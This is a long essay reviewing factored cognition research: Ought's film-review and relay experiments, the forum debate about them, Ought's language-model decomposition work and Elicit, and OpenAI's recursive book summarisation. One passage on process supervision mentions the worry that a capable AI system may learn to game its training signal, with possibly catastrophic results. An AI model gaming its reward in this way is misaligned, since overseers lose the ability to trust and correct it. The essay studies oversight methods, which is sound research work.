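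Ought found that overlooked gaps in the evidence contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. This limits what ensembling can do, because when most judges find the same misleading set of subclaims convincing, adding more judges mainly makes the wrong verdict more stable. Ensembling is better suited to individual errors, such as one judge in five misreading a quote, since the other four can outvote that judge.

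Six of the 12 rejected true claims had ambiguous or indirect evidence. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and a few short quotes can't reproduce the effect of the whole passage. Ought thought that larger trees would allow for such nuances. It may be right, but critics of factored cognition expect this sort of judgment to resist division, and the experiment doesn't show which view is correct. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of the 12 rejections, so the judges were only partly responsible for those failures.

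Several features of the design make the results hard to generalise. Ought employees wrote both the claims and the arguments. They knew the purpose of the experiment and were told to choose claims that depth-2 trees would support best. Many participants judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this when scheduling and discarded judgments from people who said earlier steps had influenced them, but the isolation was again incomplete.

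The greater limitation for claim (a) is that experts who had read the whole review did all the decomposing. The judges carried out single steps of that decomposition, with mixed success. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether people who each see a fragment could have found the decomposition.

### Disagreement over what the experiments showed

*Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020) summarised the film-review results on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. Wei Dai, a frequent participant there, later commented that the experiments "do not seem very conclusive". He noted that Ought had talked about further experiments but did not seem to have reported any, and asked what this implied for alignment schemes based on factored cognition.

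John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the answer had always been obvious. In 2022 he argued, in what he called an uharitable rant, that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen people knows how badly humans divide cognitive work. He said that coordination is scarce, as are clean boundaries between people's parts of the work. He discussed only one of Ought's experiments, the relay, and thought it had gone exactly as one should expect. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating work, until someone ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn.

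His account fits only part of what happened in Relay. Players complained about the notes, but most chains never reached a solution, and in one that did, three players built on each other's work. The film-review experiment also conflicts with a sweeping version of his view, since isolated judges could evaluate some divided arguments. But his case rested mainly on ordinary companies, which he thought provided far more evidence than any experiment, at far lower cost.

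Shah was more hopeful about factored cognition, but he had also predicted that the relay would go badly. Before anyone played, he guessed that a relay would take more than 50 times as long as he would alone to solve a hard Project Euler problem. That meant over 250 hours of work, or 1,500 players with ten minutes each. The longest chain had 41 players. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the others and find the answer.

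This weakens the relay as evidence for Wentworth's conclusion. By Bayes' rule, a failure F should change the odds that factored cognition can work only to the extent that F is more likely if it can't:

$$\frac{P(\text{can}\mid F)}{P(\text{cannot}\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid\text{can})}{P(F\mid\text{cannot})}\times\frac{P(\text{can})}{P(\text{cannot})}$$

If a chain of a few inexperienced players would probably fail either way, the first fraction on the right is close to one and the odds barely change.

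Shah also gave reasons why companies might be a poor guide. Employees often don't share their organisation's goals. A company has to teach its procedures to every employee, whereas developers could work out a protocol once for all copies of a model to use. After 100 rounds of iterated amplification with two subquestions each, the model would approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies unavailable to any human organisation.

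Wentworth accepted the point about protocols and replied that if they were so important, they should be central to the proposals, and researchers should be testing them on people now, as some of Ought's work roughly had. Relay and Mosaic had provided only a limited test, because neither had a settled protocol. On size, Wentworth answered that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that one can always speculate that a trend will reverse at some untried scale. The observed evidence on size favours Wentworth, although the organisations we can observe are all very small compared with the tree Shah had in mind.

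Wei Dai asked Wentworth why the problems of companies should carry over to HCH. Economic theories of the firm explain inefficiency largely through people's conflicting interests, and the copies of one person in HCH would have the same interests. Wentworth replied that, in his experience, start-ups of about 20 people who basically want the same thing still have plenty of coordination problems. He said it is hard to tell whose contribution mattered, even when nobody is trying to take undue credit.

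Another participant described housemates who spent hours each week during the pandemic negotiating which activities were safe. Then they agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. They trusted each other to report honestly, so conflicting aims can't fully explain why the negotiations had taken so long. None of them knew how much a restriction burdened the others. A worker with one subquestion has a similar problem, because they can't easily tell how precise the answer needs to be or how the decomposer will use it.

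Another commenter described engineering teams of ten who had to keep explaining things to each other until their knowledge overlapped heavily. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser was to change an algorithm, and only someone who understood both could see that. He expected a project to collapse if 100 people, each with a tenth of the time, replaced the ten. This objection is more specific than the comparison with bureaucracy and harder to answer, because shared goals don't help workers notice a connection to something they have never seen.

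Other commenters pointed out that groups regularly accomplish what individuals can't, often by dividing the work. Wentworth agreed that competitive markets and production lines divide some problems well. But he argued that an alignment strategy built mainly on factored cognition needs almost every problem to be divisible, because one indivisible subproblem could spoil the whole effort. That requirement is fair for such a strategy, but much too strict for factored cognition as one tool among several.

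An earlier exchange had raised doubts about whether small groups could test the idea. Harth (2020), in *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition*, introduced a mathematical treatment of the subject and contrasted it with Ought's empirical work. Harth doubted that HCH would become superintelligent, because its workers have to find good decompositions themselves. People get better at this as they learn a subject and form new concepts, which is difficult for workers who always start afresh. Debate requires only that some tree of arguments exists whose end points the judge can verify, since the debaters can find that tree. The film-review experiment was closer to debate, with experts in the role of the debaters.

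Shah, who discussed the series with Harth in the comments, gave more weight to brute force. He thought that with around 10³⁰ workers, the reasoning might not resemble anything an individual does and could succeed by trying enormous numbers of possibilities. Harth observed that iterated amplification could then work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it by, for example, having participants with little time solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read. Shah agreed, and did not expect a small number of people to manage that without further tricks, such as automating the decompositions or storing strategies for reuse. He thought Ought had looked for experiments whose success would help build a case for safety, rather than ones whose failure would refute factored cognition.

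If Shah is right, no failure in a small human tree can refute the idea. Small trees could still provide useful measurements, such as how often practised judges get a step wrong, and whether accuracy rises from depth 1 to depth 3 while each judge reads the same amount. If accuracy kept falling as trees got deeper, the appeal to 10³⁰ workers would look much less plausible. The film-review experiment was a first attempt to compare accuracy across depths, but it had only two depths with evidence and too few trees.

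Ought looked back on its human experiments in its *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in August 2022. It found Wentworth's criticism an interesting perspective but did not describe the experiments as a refutation. Ought said that choosing the right task had seemed about as hard as choosing how to divide it. When an experiment failed, it often couldn't tell whether the task needed to be simpler or the method didn't work. It also said its findings had "seemed brittle" and depended heavily on assumptions about the task, which is closer to Wei Dai's reading than to Wentworth's.

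## Ought puts language models in the participants' place, 2019–2023

In October 2019, while more than 60 people were working on its experiments, Ought explained that it used people because machine learning could not yet do open-ended reasoning. It wanted models to eventually produce the decompositions, the experts' answers and the judges' verdicts. William Saunders was already leading a few small machine learning projects at Ought, which it hoped would keep its research on people relevant to models and help it estimate when models could replace the participants.

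### GPT-2 as the decomposer

One project used Complex Web Questions, a dataset of questions that need more than one lookup, such as which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded most recently. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, split each question into subquestions. Ought's system then looked these up on Google and combined the results. It answered about 30 per cent of the questions correctly.

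Ought gave no score for the same questions without splitting, so it is hard to tell how much the splitting helped. The questions are also fairly easy to split. Someone who knows none of the answers can still see that the Rutherford question needs a list of his schools and a founding date for each.

Ought also compiled its own set of estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh. It found that GPT-2 could learn to split them from human examples only if the examples had a very regular structure. Here is one about a tiny species of frog:

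| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How many cells are in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog? | The original question |
| Formalization | number cells in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog | The quantity to estimate |
| A1 | volume adult Paedophryne amauensis frog | One subquestion |
| A2 | volume cell in adult Paedophryne amauensis frog | Another subquestion |
| Aggregation | A1 / A2 | How to combine the answers |

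GPT-2's predictions matched the human steps 15 per cent of the time. That may understate its ability, because an equally good step, such as dividing the frog's mass by the mass of a typical cell, presumably wouldn't count as a match. But a match also proves little, since the model can propose dividing one volume by the other without being able to estimate either. Ought described the results of both projects as weak initial evidence that training language models on decomposition might be promising.

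To estimate how much data it would need, Ought relied on an earlier finding that a model's error L tends to fall as a power of the number of training examples D:

$$L(D) = aD^{-b}$$

Halving the error then always takes $k = 2^{1/b}$ times as much data. If k is 10, cutting the error to a quarter takes 100 times as much. Ought found the same pattern on small decomposition tasks and used its estimates of k to help choose the format in the table.

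In both projects the model was the decomposer. Ought's later recipes mostly gave that job back to a person.

### Why the human experiments stopped

Ought said in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had wrapped up its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019, but it gave no reason. The film-review report, published in January 2020, did not announce an end to the work. Ought (2020) still hoped to test deeper trees and much longer texts, including entire collections of books. Wei Dai asked under Evans's summary what had happened, and his question still had no reply there two years later.

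Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (October 2020) comes closest to giving a reason for stopping the experiments. Ought wanted to make good reasoning abundant and wrote that "human work is too expensive" for that. This explains why Ought wanted to automate reasoning in the long run, but not why the experiments stopped when they did, because Ought already had that goal while they were running. The same post listed factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches", so Ought did not think the experiments had settled the question.

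Any further explanation is inference. It probably mattered that the trees were too large, the results were brittle, and Ought often couldn't tell whether a task or the method was at fault. Better models are unlikely to have been the immediate cause, because GPT-2 was far from able to do the participants' work and OpenAI didn't release its much more capable successor, GPT-3, until mid-2020. GPT-3 may help explain why Ought never went back to experiments with people. Lack of money isn't an obvious explanation, since Ought's *Updates* lists $3.8 million in new donations between the film-review report and the forecasting post.

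### Forecasts, then research papers

Judgmental forecasting relies mainly on human judgment because there is too little relevant data for a statistical model. *Delegate a forecast* presented Ought's forecasting work as an extension of its earlier research on delegating reasoning. Ought built a forecasting app called Elicit, where forecasters could break a question into parts, record their reasons and turn their beliefs into a probability distribution.

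At first users did most of the thinking. Ought planned for Elicit to learn by imitating the steps that users recorded, then suggest more and more of those steps, until it could propose a whole decomposition for the user to accept or reject. Ought had dropped the limits on people before models did much of the work, so these users could read whatever they wanted, think for days and see all the parts of a question at once.

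By December 2020, jungofthewon was inviting LessWrong readers to try a new version of the tool (*Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant*, 2020). Ought had come to think that research was the bottleneck for many forecasts, and Elicit became an assistant for reviewing scientific literature. Ought's *Elicit* gives several reasons for starting with literature review, including that it has well-developed methods and that researchers wanted help with it most.

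In a literature review, Elicit can find papers, answer a question from each one and then summarise the answers. Ought called Elicit's architecture "an implementation of factored cognition", but it is one only in the sense of claim (b), because it doesn't involve people with little time or context.

### The case for supervising process

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) gives the argument for this design. It describes a spectrum of machine learning systems. At one end, developers train the whole system on the quality of its final results. At the other end, called process supervision, people understand the individual steps and check or reward them directly.

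To help someone decide whether to take iron supplements, developers could train a model to give answers that users rate highly. A process-based system would instead make the question more precise and search for relevant papers. For each study, it would check whether the participants resembled the user, whether the trial was randomised and how high the risk of bias was. Then it would summarise the studies that passed. A user who doubted the conclusion could look up which studies the system rejected and why.

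Dividing a system into parts isn't enough to make it process-based. MuZero, a DeepMind system that reached expert level at Go, chess and shogi, has a part that looks like a model of the world, because it predicts what follows an action. But DeepMind trained all the parts together to maximise reward, so the information passed between them may not mean anything to a person.

Ought had two arguments for process, one about usefulness and one about safety. Developers can't wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast was right and then train on the result, but if the forecast can be reduced to short steps that people can judge now, developers can train on those steps. On safety, Ought shared the worry behind iterated amplification that a capable system may learn to game its training signal, and thought this could ultimately lead to catastrophe. It expected less risk if developers trained each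 part on its own limited role, because they would then never optimise the whole system for one measure of success.

Both arguments depend on someone being able to divide the task. The post calls this the fundamental problem and says that either the system's designer or the system itself, while running, can do it. The post does not mention people who see only part of the task, though in 2018 Ought had asked whether such people could find good ways to divide it. By 2022, Ought was mostly asking whether divided systems could perform as well as undivided ones.

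Ought expected this to be difficult. Training all the parts together nearly always improves the chosen measure, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings. End-to-end training had replaced earlier, more structured systems in both computer vision and language processing. Still, Ought thought that even a partial shift towards process would help, and that developers would need the relevant know-how if early advanced systems caused trouble.

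*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), Ought's main paper on the new approach, cites one direct comparison of the two kinds of training. Uesato and colleagues had found that feedback on each step of a maths word problem made the reasoning more accurate than feedback on the final answer, but required more labelling. This supports part of Ought's case, although forecasts and policies, unlike maths problems, often don't have an answer that anyone can check.

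### Software for dividing work between model calls

In October 2022, Ought (2022) released the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool it had been using to develop Elicit, along with a tutorial. ICE runs recipes and records the input and output of every step. A single run can involve thousands of model calls, and a programmer can open any of them to see what went wrong.

ICE can also run a recipe without the model, and the programmer types in the answers instead. Because one person answers every question, this mode does not isolate the parts of the task from each other.

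Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing (2022), in *Factored Cognition Primer*, the tutorial, include a recipe that resembles Ought's original scheme. One call asks the model for two to five subquestions that make sense by themselves. Separate calls answer them, and a final call uses those answers to respond to the original question. At depth 2, the subquestions go through the same procedure before the model answers them. If the model always asks five subquestions, the number of calls at depth d is

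$$C(d) = 2 + 5\,C(d-1), \qquad C(0)=1$$

That makes 7 calls at depth 1 and 37 at depth 2.

The example question is how creatine, a dietary supplement, affects cognition. The model's subquestions were what creatine is, what cognition is, how creatine affects cognition, and what benefits and side effects it has for cognition. At depth 0, the model answered that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. It described the effect as mixed at depth 1 and inconclusive at depth 2.

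The deeper answers sound more careful but may not be more accurate. Three of the five subquestions largely repeat the original one, and the model answered all five from memory without looking at any studies. The tutorial shows one run at each depth and does not measure accuracy.

Some evidence suggests that such recipes could help. Press and colleagues, whose work Reppert and colleagues review, found that even when a model could answer every subquestion correctly, it got the full question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Having the model ask and answer follow-up questions reduced these failures.

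Stuhlmüller and colleagues also use a model as a judge, much as Ought had used people in factored evaluation. In one example, the model checks the answer to a word problem that comes down to sharing 96 cookies among 16 people. It assigns the correct answer, 6, only a 7 per cent probability of being right, which rises to 32 per cent when the prompt includes the full working. The tutorial then has the model check the steps one at a time, as participants had done with the film reviews.

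In the creatine recipe, the model chose the subquestions and saw only one at a time when answering them. An experiment with that recipe could have tested whether models can find good decompositions, but the experiments in *Iterated Decomposition* mostly tested programs that a person had divided up in advance.

### A recipe for finding the placebo

One of these programs looks for placebos in reports of medical trials. A placebo is an inactive substitute for the treatment, given so that participants don't know which group they are in. Someone reviewing the evidence for a drug needs to know whether each trial used one and what it was.

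Elicit already had a two-step method for such questions. A ranking model chose the most relevant paragraph of the paper, and text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, answered from that paragraph. Stuhlmüller, who ran this part of the study, developed a longer program. In a simplified example from the paper, the program reads about a trial that gave either azithromycin, an antibiotic, or a placebo to communities in Malawi, Niger and Tanzania:

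1. The model compares pairs of paragraphs and picks the one that better describes the arms of the trial, the groups that received different treatments. The program keeps the best paragraphs.
2. The model reads those paragraphs and lists the arms as azithromycin and placebo.
3. The program ranks the paragraphs again for each arm, and the model describes it. It finds that the placebo group got the same liquid without the drug, in an identical bottle.
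4. The model gets both descriptions and answers that the trial used a placebo.
5. The next call asks whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The model answers "Yes", so the program changes the result of this branch to "Unclear".
6. In a second branch, the model gets each paragraph in a separate call and answers whether it shows that the trial used a placebo.
7. The program combines these answers. It returns "No" if any paragraph indicates that there was no placebo. Otherwise, one "Yes" is enough for a "Yes".
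8. The program combines the two branches. The second branch returned "Yes" and the first did not contradict it, so the final answer is "Yes".
9. The program ranks the paragraphs once more, and the model uses the best ones to describe the placebo.

The answer at step 5 was wrong. The bottles were identical and had the same labels, so participants should not have been able to tell which group they were in. Whenever the first branch tentatively found a placebo, it also found that participants might know their group, and ended up with "Unclear". Almost all of the improvement over the old method came from the second branch.

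The researchers found this error by reading the traces in ICE. Nobody could have seen it from the final answers, which were nearly always right, so this is good evidence for the part of claim (b) about inspection. It is only one case, though, and the people who found the error had built the program. A user who just wants to know about a placebo may never open the trace.

Some of the reasoning within the steps is also harder to check. In several calls, the model writes out its thoughts before answering, and Reppert and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify whether the model needed that text to reach its answer. The text's role would be clearer if a separate call had to answer from it alone.

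### Finding the step that failed

Reppert and colleagues call their method iterated decomposition. It starts with a simple program, such as one that finds the right section of a paper and uses it to answer a question. The programmer runs it on papers with known answers, picks out the mistakes and reads the traces to find which step caused them. The programmer then splits that step further, gives it more context or rewrites its instructions, and runs the program again, repeating the process until the program is good enough or the budget runs out.

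Elicit's old method failed to recognise the placebo in 14 trials. In every case, the ranking model had missed the most useful paragraph. In a trial of vitamin C for patients with sepsis, it picked a passage about the results that mentioned the placebo group but didn't describe the placebo. Another part of the paper explained that the placebo was dextrose in water. Stuhlmüller's program fixed this by letting the answer depend on more than one paragraph.

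The next task was to list the experiments in a paper, the arms of each experiment, and adherence, meaning how well the participants in each arm followed the treatment. The old method got 64 of 135 adherence answers wrong. Of these, 51 wrongly stated that the paper did not mention adherence, and the ranking step again caused all 51 errors.

To measure how much ranking errors lowered accuracy, the researchers replaced the ranking step with an oracle that always found the right paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 53 to 77 per cent. Mosaic had used oracles for a different purpose, to save work on easy branches. Even with perfect ranking, 23 per cent of answers were wrong, so the answering step also needed improvement.

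The researchers then used text-davinci-002 to choose the paragraphs too. They gave it a paragraph and the question and measured how strongly it expected the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If this sentence consists of tokens x₁ to xₜ, the score is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to each token, given the text before it. A low score suggests that the paragraph contains an answer, so the program kept every paragraph with a low enough score. It found 76 per cent of the relevant paragraphs, up from 9 per cent, and accuracy on adherence rose to 61 per cent. The researchers also added a few examples of experts answering the same kind of question, to show the model how much detail to include. Accuracy then reached 70 per cent.

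Dividing the task into more steps did not always help. One extra step removed any of the chosen paragraphs that seemed unnecessary when all were considered together. Another added context from earlier in the paper to make each paragraph self-contained. Without the expert examples, adding either step reduced accuracy on adherence from 61 to 54 per cent. The best program used the same two steps as Elicit's old method, finding paragraphs and answering from them, so the improvement on this task came from doing those steps better.

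The last task used QASPER, a dataset of questions about papers on natural language processing. The researchers took the best program from the adherence task and gave it examples from QASPER. This was a better test of whether the method generalises, because they had not designed the program for these questions.

### How much the programs improved

| Task | Test items | Elicit's old method | Best program |
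|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper contain? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What were the arms? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How good was adherence? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

(A score of 55 per cent isn't possible if 50 items are each marked right or wrong, so the researchers probably scored the arms in some other way.)

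These are large improvements, but the old method is sometimes a weak baseline. Only 56 of the 135 arms had any information about adherence, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have been right 59 per cent of the time. That is better than Elicit's old method and only 11 percentage points worse than the best program.

For the first placebo question, the researchers tested a keyword rule that answers "no placebo" if the paper contains a phrase such as "open-label", and otherwise answers "placebo" if it finds that word. The rule scored 94 per cent, so the recipe, with all its model calls, got only two more of the 48 trials right. The recipe was much better at describing the placebo, scoring 65 per cent compared with 10 per cent. Dividing the work seems to have helped mainly where the answer was spread over several paragraphs.

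The most relevant comparison for claim (b) is with a single undivided prompt. The researchers put as much of each paper as possible into one prompt, asked the model to think step by step and then asked the two placebo questions. The model scored 69 per cent on the first and 30 per cent on the second. But text-davinci-002 could handle only 4,096 tokens, including its own answer, so the prompt often left out part of the paper, while the recipe could go through all of it.

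The placebo results therefore support claim (b) for models that can't read the whole text at once. They don't show that a divided program would beat later models, which can read the entire paper at once. Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions helped mainly by making better use of long texts.

The researchers called their test sets "held-out", meaning separate from the examples used for development. However, they analysed 14 mistakes on the first placebo question and 64 on adherence, exactly as many as Elicit's old method made on the test items. They may have noticed the same problems on other examples first, and the ideas for the placebo recipe came from reading a separate set of papers. But if the test results influenced any of the changes, the final scores are probably a little too high.

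### Who does the work now

By 2023, most of the jobs in Ought's experiments had changed hands:

| Job | Mosaic, 2018 | Film reviews, 2019–2020 | Placebo recipe, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the task | Participants who saw one question at a time | Experts who had read the review | A programmer who had studied many papers |
| Handling one piece | Participants, usually with 90 seconds | Judges with a few hundred characters of evidence | A language model, in one call |
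| Combining the pieces | Participants | A fixed rule | Program code and more model calls |

People also supplied the correct answers for the placebo and adherence tasks. Two contractors each wrote an answer separately, and someone at Ought used both to write the final version, often making substantial changes. Like the programmer, they could read the entire paper.

These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about claim (a). A person with ninety seconds could probably tell whether one paragraph mentions a placebo. The harder part was realising that the program should check every paragraph, which the researchers did by reading many papers and seeing that evidence about placebos was often scattered and sometimes contradictory. Nobody asked a person with only one paragraph to come up with the same plan. Reppert and colleagues also described nearly all existing decompositions, including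 to some extent their own, as fairly simple, even when they involve hundreds of calls.

Ought wanted to supervise process because outcomes aren't available for many important tasks, but the programmer in these experiments always knew the correct answer and used it to decide which steps to improve. Without it, the programmer would have had to notice from the steps alone that something was wrong. That might have been possible with the identical bottles, but would have been harder with the vitamin C trial, where nothing in the chosen paragraph showed that the paper described the placebo elsewhere.

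The researchers expected models to take over most of this work too. They imagined that programmers would first use better tools to improve a decomposition many times a day, and that models would later learn to find the failing steps and change the program while it ran. People could still, in principle, understand how the system reached its answers.

### Elicit after it left Ought

In 2022, Ought said that Elicit's literature reviews ran on general-purpose software for programs made up of many language model calls. Elicit later became an independent public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) and raised $9 million in venture funding. The spin-off is the latest entry in Ought's list of updates, which includes no return to experiments with people.

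A company that sells answers to researchers has good reason to merge steps when a newer model can do them together more cheaply or more accurately. Ought had expected this kind of pressure on any process-based system. The company also has reason to keep some steps visible for users who need to check where an answer came from, but it can do that without dividing the work as finely as the placebo recipe did.

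The idea of process supervision also spread beyond Ought. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* discusses a version that Holden Karnofsky had described. It cites Ought's post but credits the idea mainly to Christiano. According to a note from January 2025, the idea is now also known as MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). Developers train a system to take steps that an overseer approves of now, while the overseer considers the long-term consequences. The overseer may study the entire task before approving a step, so this supervision doesn't depend on people being able to work from fragments.

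## People judging a model's partial summaries of books, 2021

OpenAI had already tried a form of process supervision in 2021. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained models from the GPT-3 family to summarise entire novels. The model did every part of the task. Paid labellers wrote example summaries for single parts or judged the model's attempts, without reading the book.

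OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presents the project as a test of ways to supervise models when their work is too long or difficult for people to check directly. Supervising book summaries is slow because people have to read the books. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book and more than an hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as they spent on one piece. In the time needed for 100,000 examples and judgments of pieces, they could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

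### How the program cuts a book

In Wu and colleagues' general scheme, a model can either generate a simpler task to be answered or respond to the task it has. They trained their model only to respond, and an ordinary program split up the task by a fixed rule. If a text is short enough, the model summarises it directly. If not, the program cuts it into chunks of similar length, has the model summarise each one, and joins the summaries. It then applies the same rule to the joined summaries until only one summary is left. The program cuts at chapter boundaries or blank lines where it can, but takes no account of the plot.

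A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone. The model therefore also receives earlier summaries from the same level of the tree, as many as fit within its context limit of 2,048 tokens, but nothing from later in the book. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, for example, it also gets the summaries of pages 1 to 4.

The passages at the bottom of the tree are about 600 tokens long. At roughly four tokens for every three English words, a book of 100,000 words has

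$$\frac{100{,}000 \times 4/3}{600} \approx 222$$

passages. The rest of the tree follows from the number of summaries that the program joins at each level:

| Level | What the model summarises | Number of pieces | Maximum length of each summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 222 | 128 tokens |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries | About 20 | 192 tokens |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries | 3 | 384 tokens |
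| 3 | 3 summaries | 1 | 384 tokens |

That makes about 246 pieces, which fits the averages Wu and colleagues give for their books, about 200 passages and 20 pieces at the next level. Shorter works need fewer levels. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives the example of *Romeo and Juliet*, whose 25,433 words became 72 summaries, then seven, then one of 116 words.

The researchers aimed to shorten the text five- to tenfold at most steps, so the first step alone removes 80 to 90 per cent of the book. The final summary has fewer than two tokens for each original passage. Most of the cutting therefore happens at the bottom of the tree, before the model has any information about how the story ends.

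### Turning judgments into training

Labellers supplied demonstrations and comparisons. For a demonstration, a labeller summarised the text of one piece, and the researchers trained the model to imitate the summary (behavioural cloning). For a comparison, a labeller read two of the model's summaries of the same text and chose the better one. Under the guidelines, labellers considered whether a summary covered the important information, was accurate and made sense by itself. Higher in the tree, they also considered whether it described larger themes instead of listing events.

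The researchers used the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each summary a score r. The difference between two scores predicts the log odds that a labeller would prefer summary A to summary B:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = r(A)-r(B)$$

Reinforcement learning then adjusted the summarising model to produce summaries y with a high value of

$$r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

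Here π(y) is the probability the current model gives to the summary, and π₀(y) is the probability given by the model that learned from demonstrations. The second term penalises the current model for moving too far from that starting point, since the reward model's scores may be less reliable farther away. In most runs β was 0.02.

Each partial summary had its own reward, and no reward passed from one summary to another. If a summary of chapter 2 left out a clue that mattered in chapter 30, that summary's reward stayed the same even if the omission made the summary of the whole book worse.

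At the bottom level, labellers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, 4 minutes to write a summary and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries. They usually made three comparisons after reading each text once, so a comparison took about a third as long as a demonstration (a summary written by a labeller). Across the levels, a demonstration or a set of three comparisons generally took 10 to 15 minutes, close to the fifteen minutes in Ought's thought experiment, although nobody enforced a limit.

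Labellers judged a summary only against the text the model was given. If a lower summary confused two brothers, a higher summary based on it that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the book and use the lower summaries only as an aid, but the models' context windows were too small and the labelling would have become harder.

### Why training began with the opening pages

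Above the bottom level, the model summarizes its own summaries. If training on those levels had started too early, people would have had to judge summaries of nonsense. Each round of training also changes the lower-level summaries, so the model's inputs at higher levels differ from the ones it was trained on.

Wu and colleagues started with the first 10 to 13 passages of each book. When the model's summaries of these looked reasonable, they added the piece that combines those summaries. They trained on pieces from the whole tree only later. They used their judgment to decide when to move on, without a fixed test.

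The middle stage covered only about the first twentieth of a 100,000-word book, yet models trained up to that point summarised whole books about as well as those trained on the full tree. The pieces are so alike that training on opening chapters carries over to later ones. This saves a lot of labour, but it requires a task where every piece has the same form. A tree of questions about a design document would lack this advantage, because checking a cost estimate and assessing a safety risk require different work.

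The last 175-billion-parameter model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it, with lower ratings at every level, and the researchers reported most results for the earlier model. They considered several explanations, including that labellers agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. None clearly explained why the model got worse with more data, and the researchers could not rule out a bug or chance variation between runs.

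### What people who read the books thought

For the main evaluation, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. The models could not have seen these books in training. Two labellers read each book and each wrote a summary, then rated the other's summary and the models' summaries from 1 to 7. The labellers agreed almost 80 per cent of the time about which of two model summaries was better.

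The researchers tested models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, and compared behavioural cloning with reinforcement learning on the first part of the tree and on the full tree. Each version wrote three summaries per book. Just over 5 per cent of the best large model's summaries (about six of 120) scored 6 out of 7, and over 15 per cent scored 5. According to OpenAI, 6 is similar to the average rating of the human summaries. On average, the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human ones.

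The three summaries of a book could differ considerably even when the model chose its words without randomness, because the program varied where it cut the text. This is a problem for a method with a fixed rule, since a reader would not expect the summary of a novel to depend on whether a passage ended one paragraph earlier.

Summaries of whole books were also rated lower than partial summaries at any level. Mistakes at each level carry over to the next, so readers could dislike the final summary even when labellers were satisfied with most of the partial ones. The book evaluation was valuable because it compared judgments of the partial summaries with the opinion of someone who knew the whole book.

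### Mistakes that come from seeing one passage

In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model summarised the passage as a marriage proposal. A labeller who saw only this passage could have made the same mistake or approved the summary. Judges in Ought's film-review experiment had the same difficulty when a quote was misleading without the rest of the review.

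Labellers reported that confusion about characters was the most frequent and serious problem. In Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant*, Finn dies in a crash and watches over her family as a ghost, while her best friend Mo survives. In one summary, which readers rated 2 out of 7, Mo dies in the crash but later notices her mother standing alone at a wedding. The model probably mistook Finn, the narrator, for Mo in some passages. No later step corrected this, although the finished summary contradicts itself.

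The model also made mistakes in choosing what to keep. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events, gave too much space to the beginning of the book or lost track of flashbacks. Wu and colleagues thought that some of these problems might be impossible to fix with better training. In a mystery, a detail may become important only at the end. Love or resentment may be the main theme of a book but build up through hints that are each too small for a chapter summary. All six non-fiction books in the test ranked among the top 11 by the model's average rating, perhaps because their main points are easier to recognise within a single passage.

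These failures are good examples of how dividing a book can lose context, but they do not show how much of the gap between the model's summaries and human ones came from the division. The human summarisers had read the whole book, but they were also better at summarising than GPT-3. Some of the worst model summaries repeated one sentence many times, which a lack of context does not explain.

### What the judgments of pieces tested

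The experiment provides fairly good evidence that people can train a model by judging small pieces of its work. Readers who had read the full books significantly preferred summaries from the 175-billion-parameter models trained on comparisons to summaries from those trained only on demonstrations. The labellers had not read the books when they made the comparisons, so their judgments of the pieces carried useful information about the quality of the whole summary.

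The models trained on comparisons also had more training data, which could explain the result. Wu and colleagues checked this with a smaller model on the opening passages. A model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and about 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. With half as much data, the two methods performed about equally well, so comparisons helped mainly once the model could already write decent summaries.

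The labellers were less strictly bounded than Ought's participants. They usually worked through a book's opening passages in order, so they remembered more of the story than the model had access to. The researchers later listed this arrangement among their mistakes because it created a mismatch between labellers and model, not because they wanted the labellers isolated.

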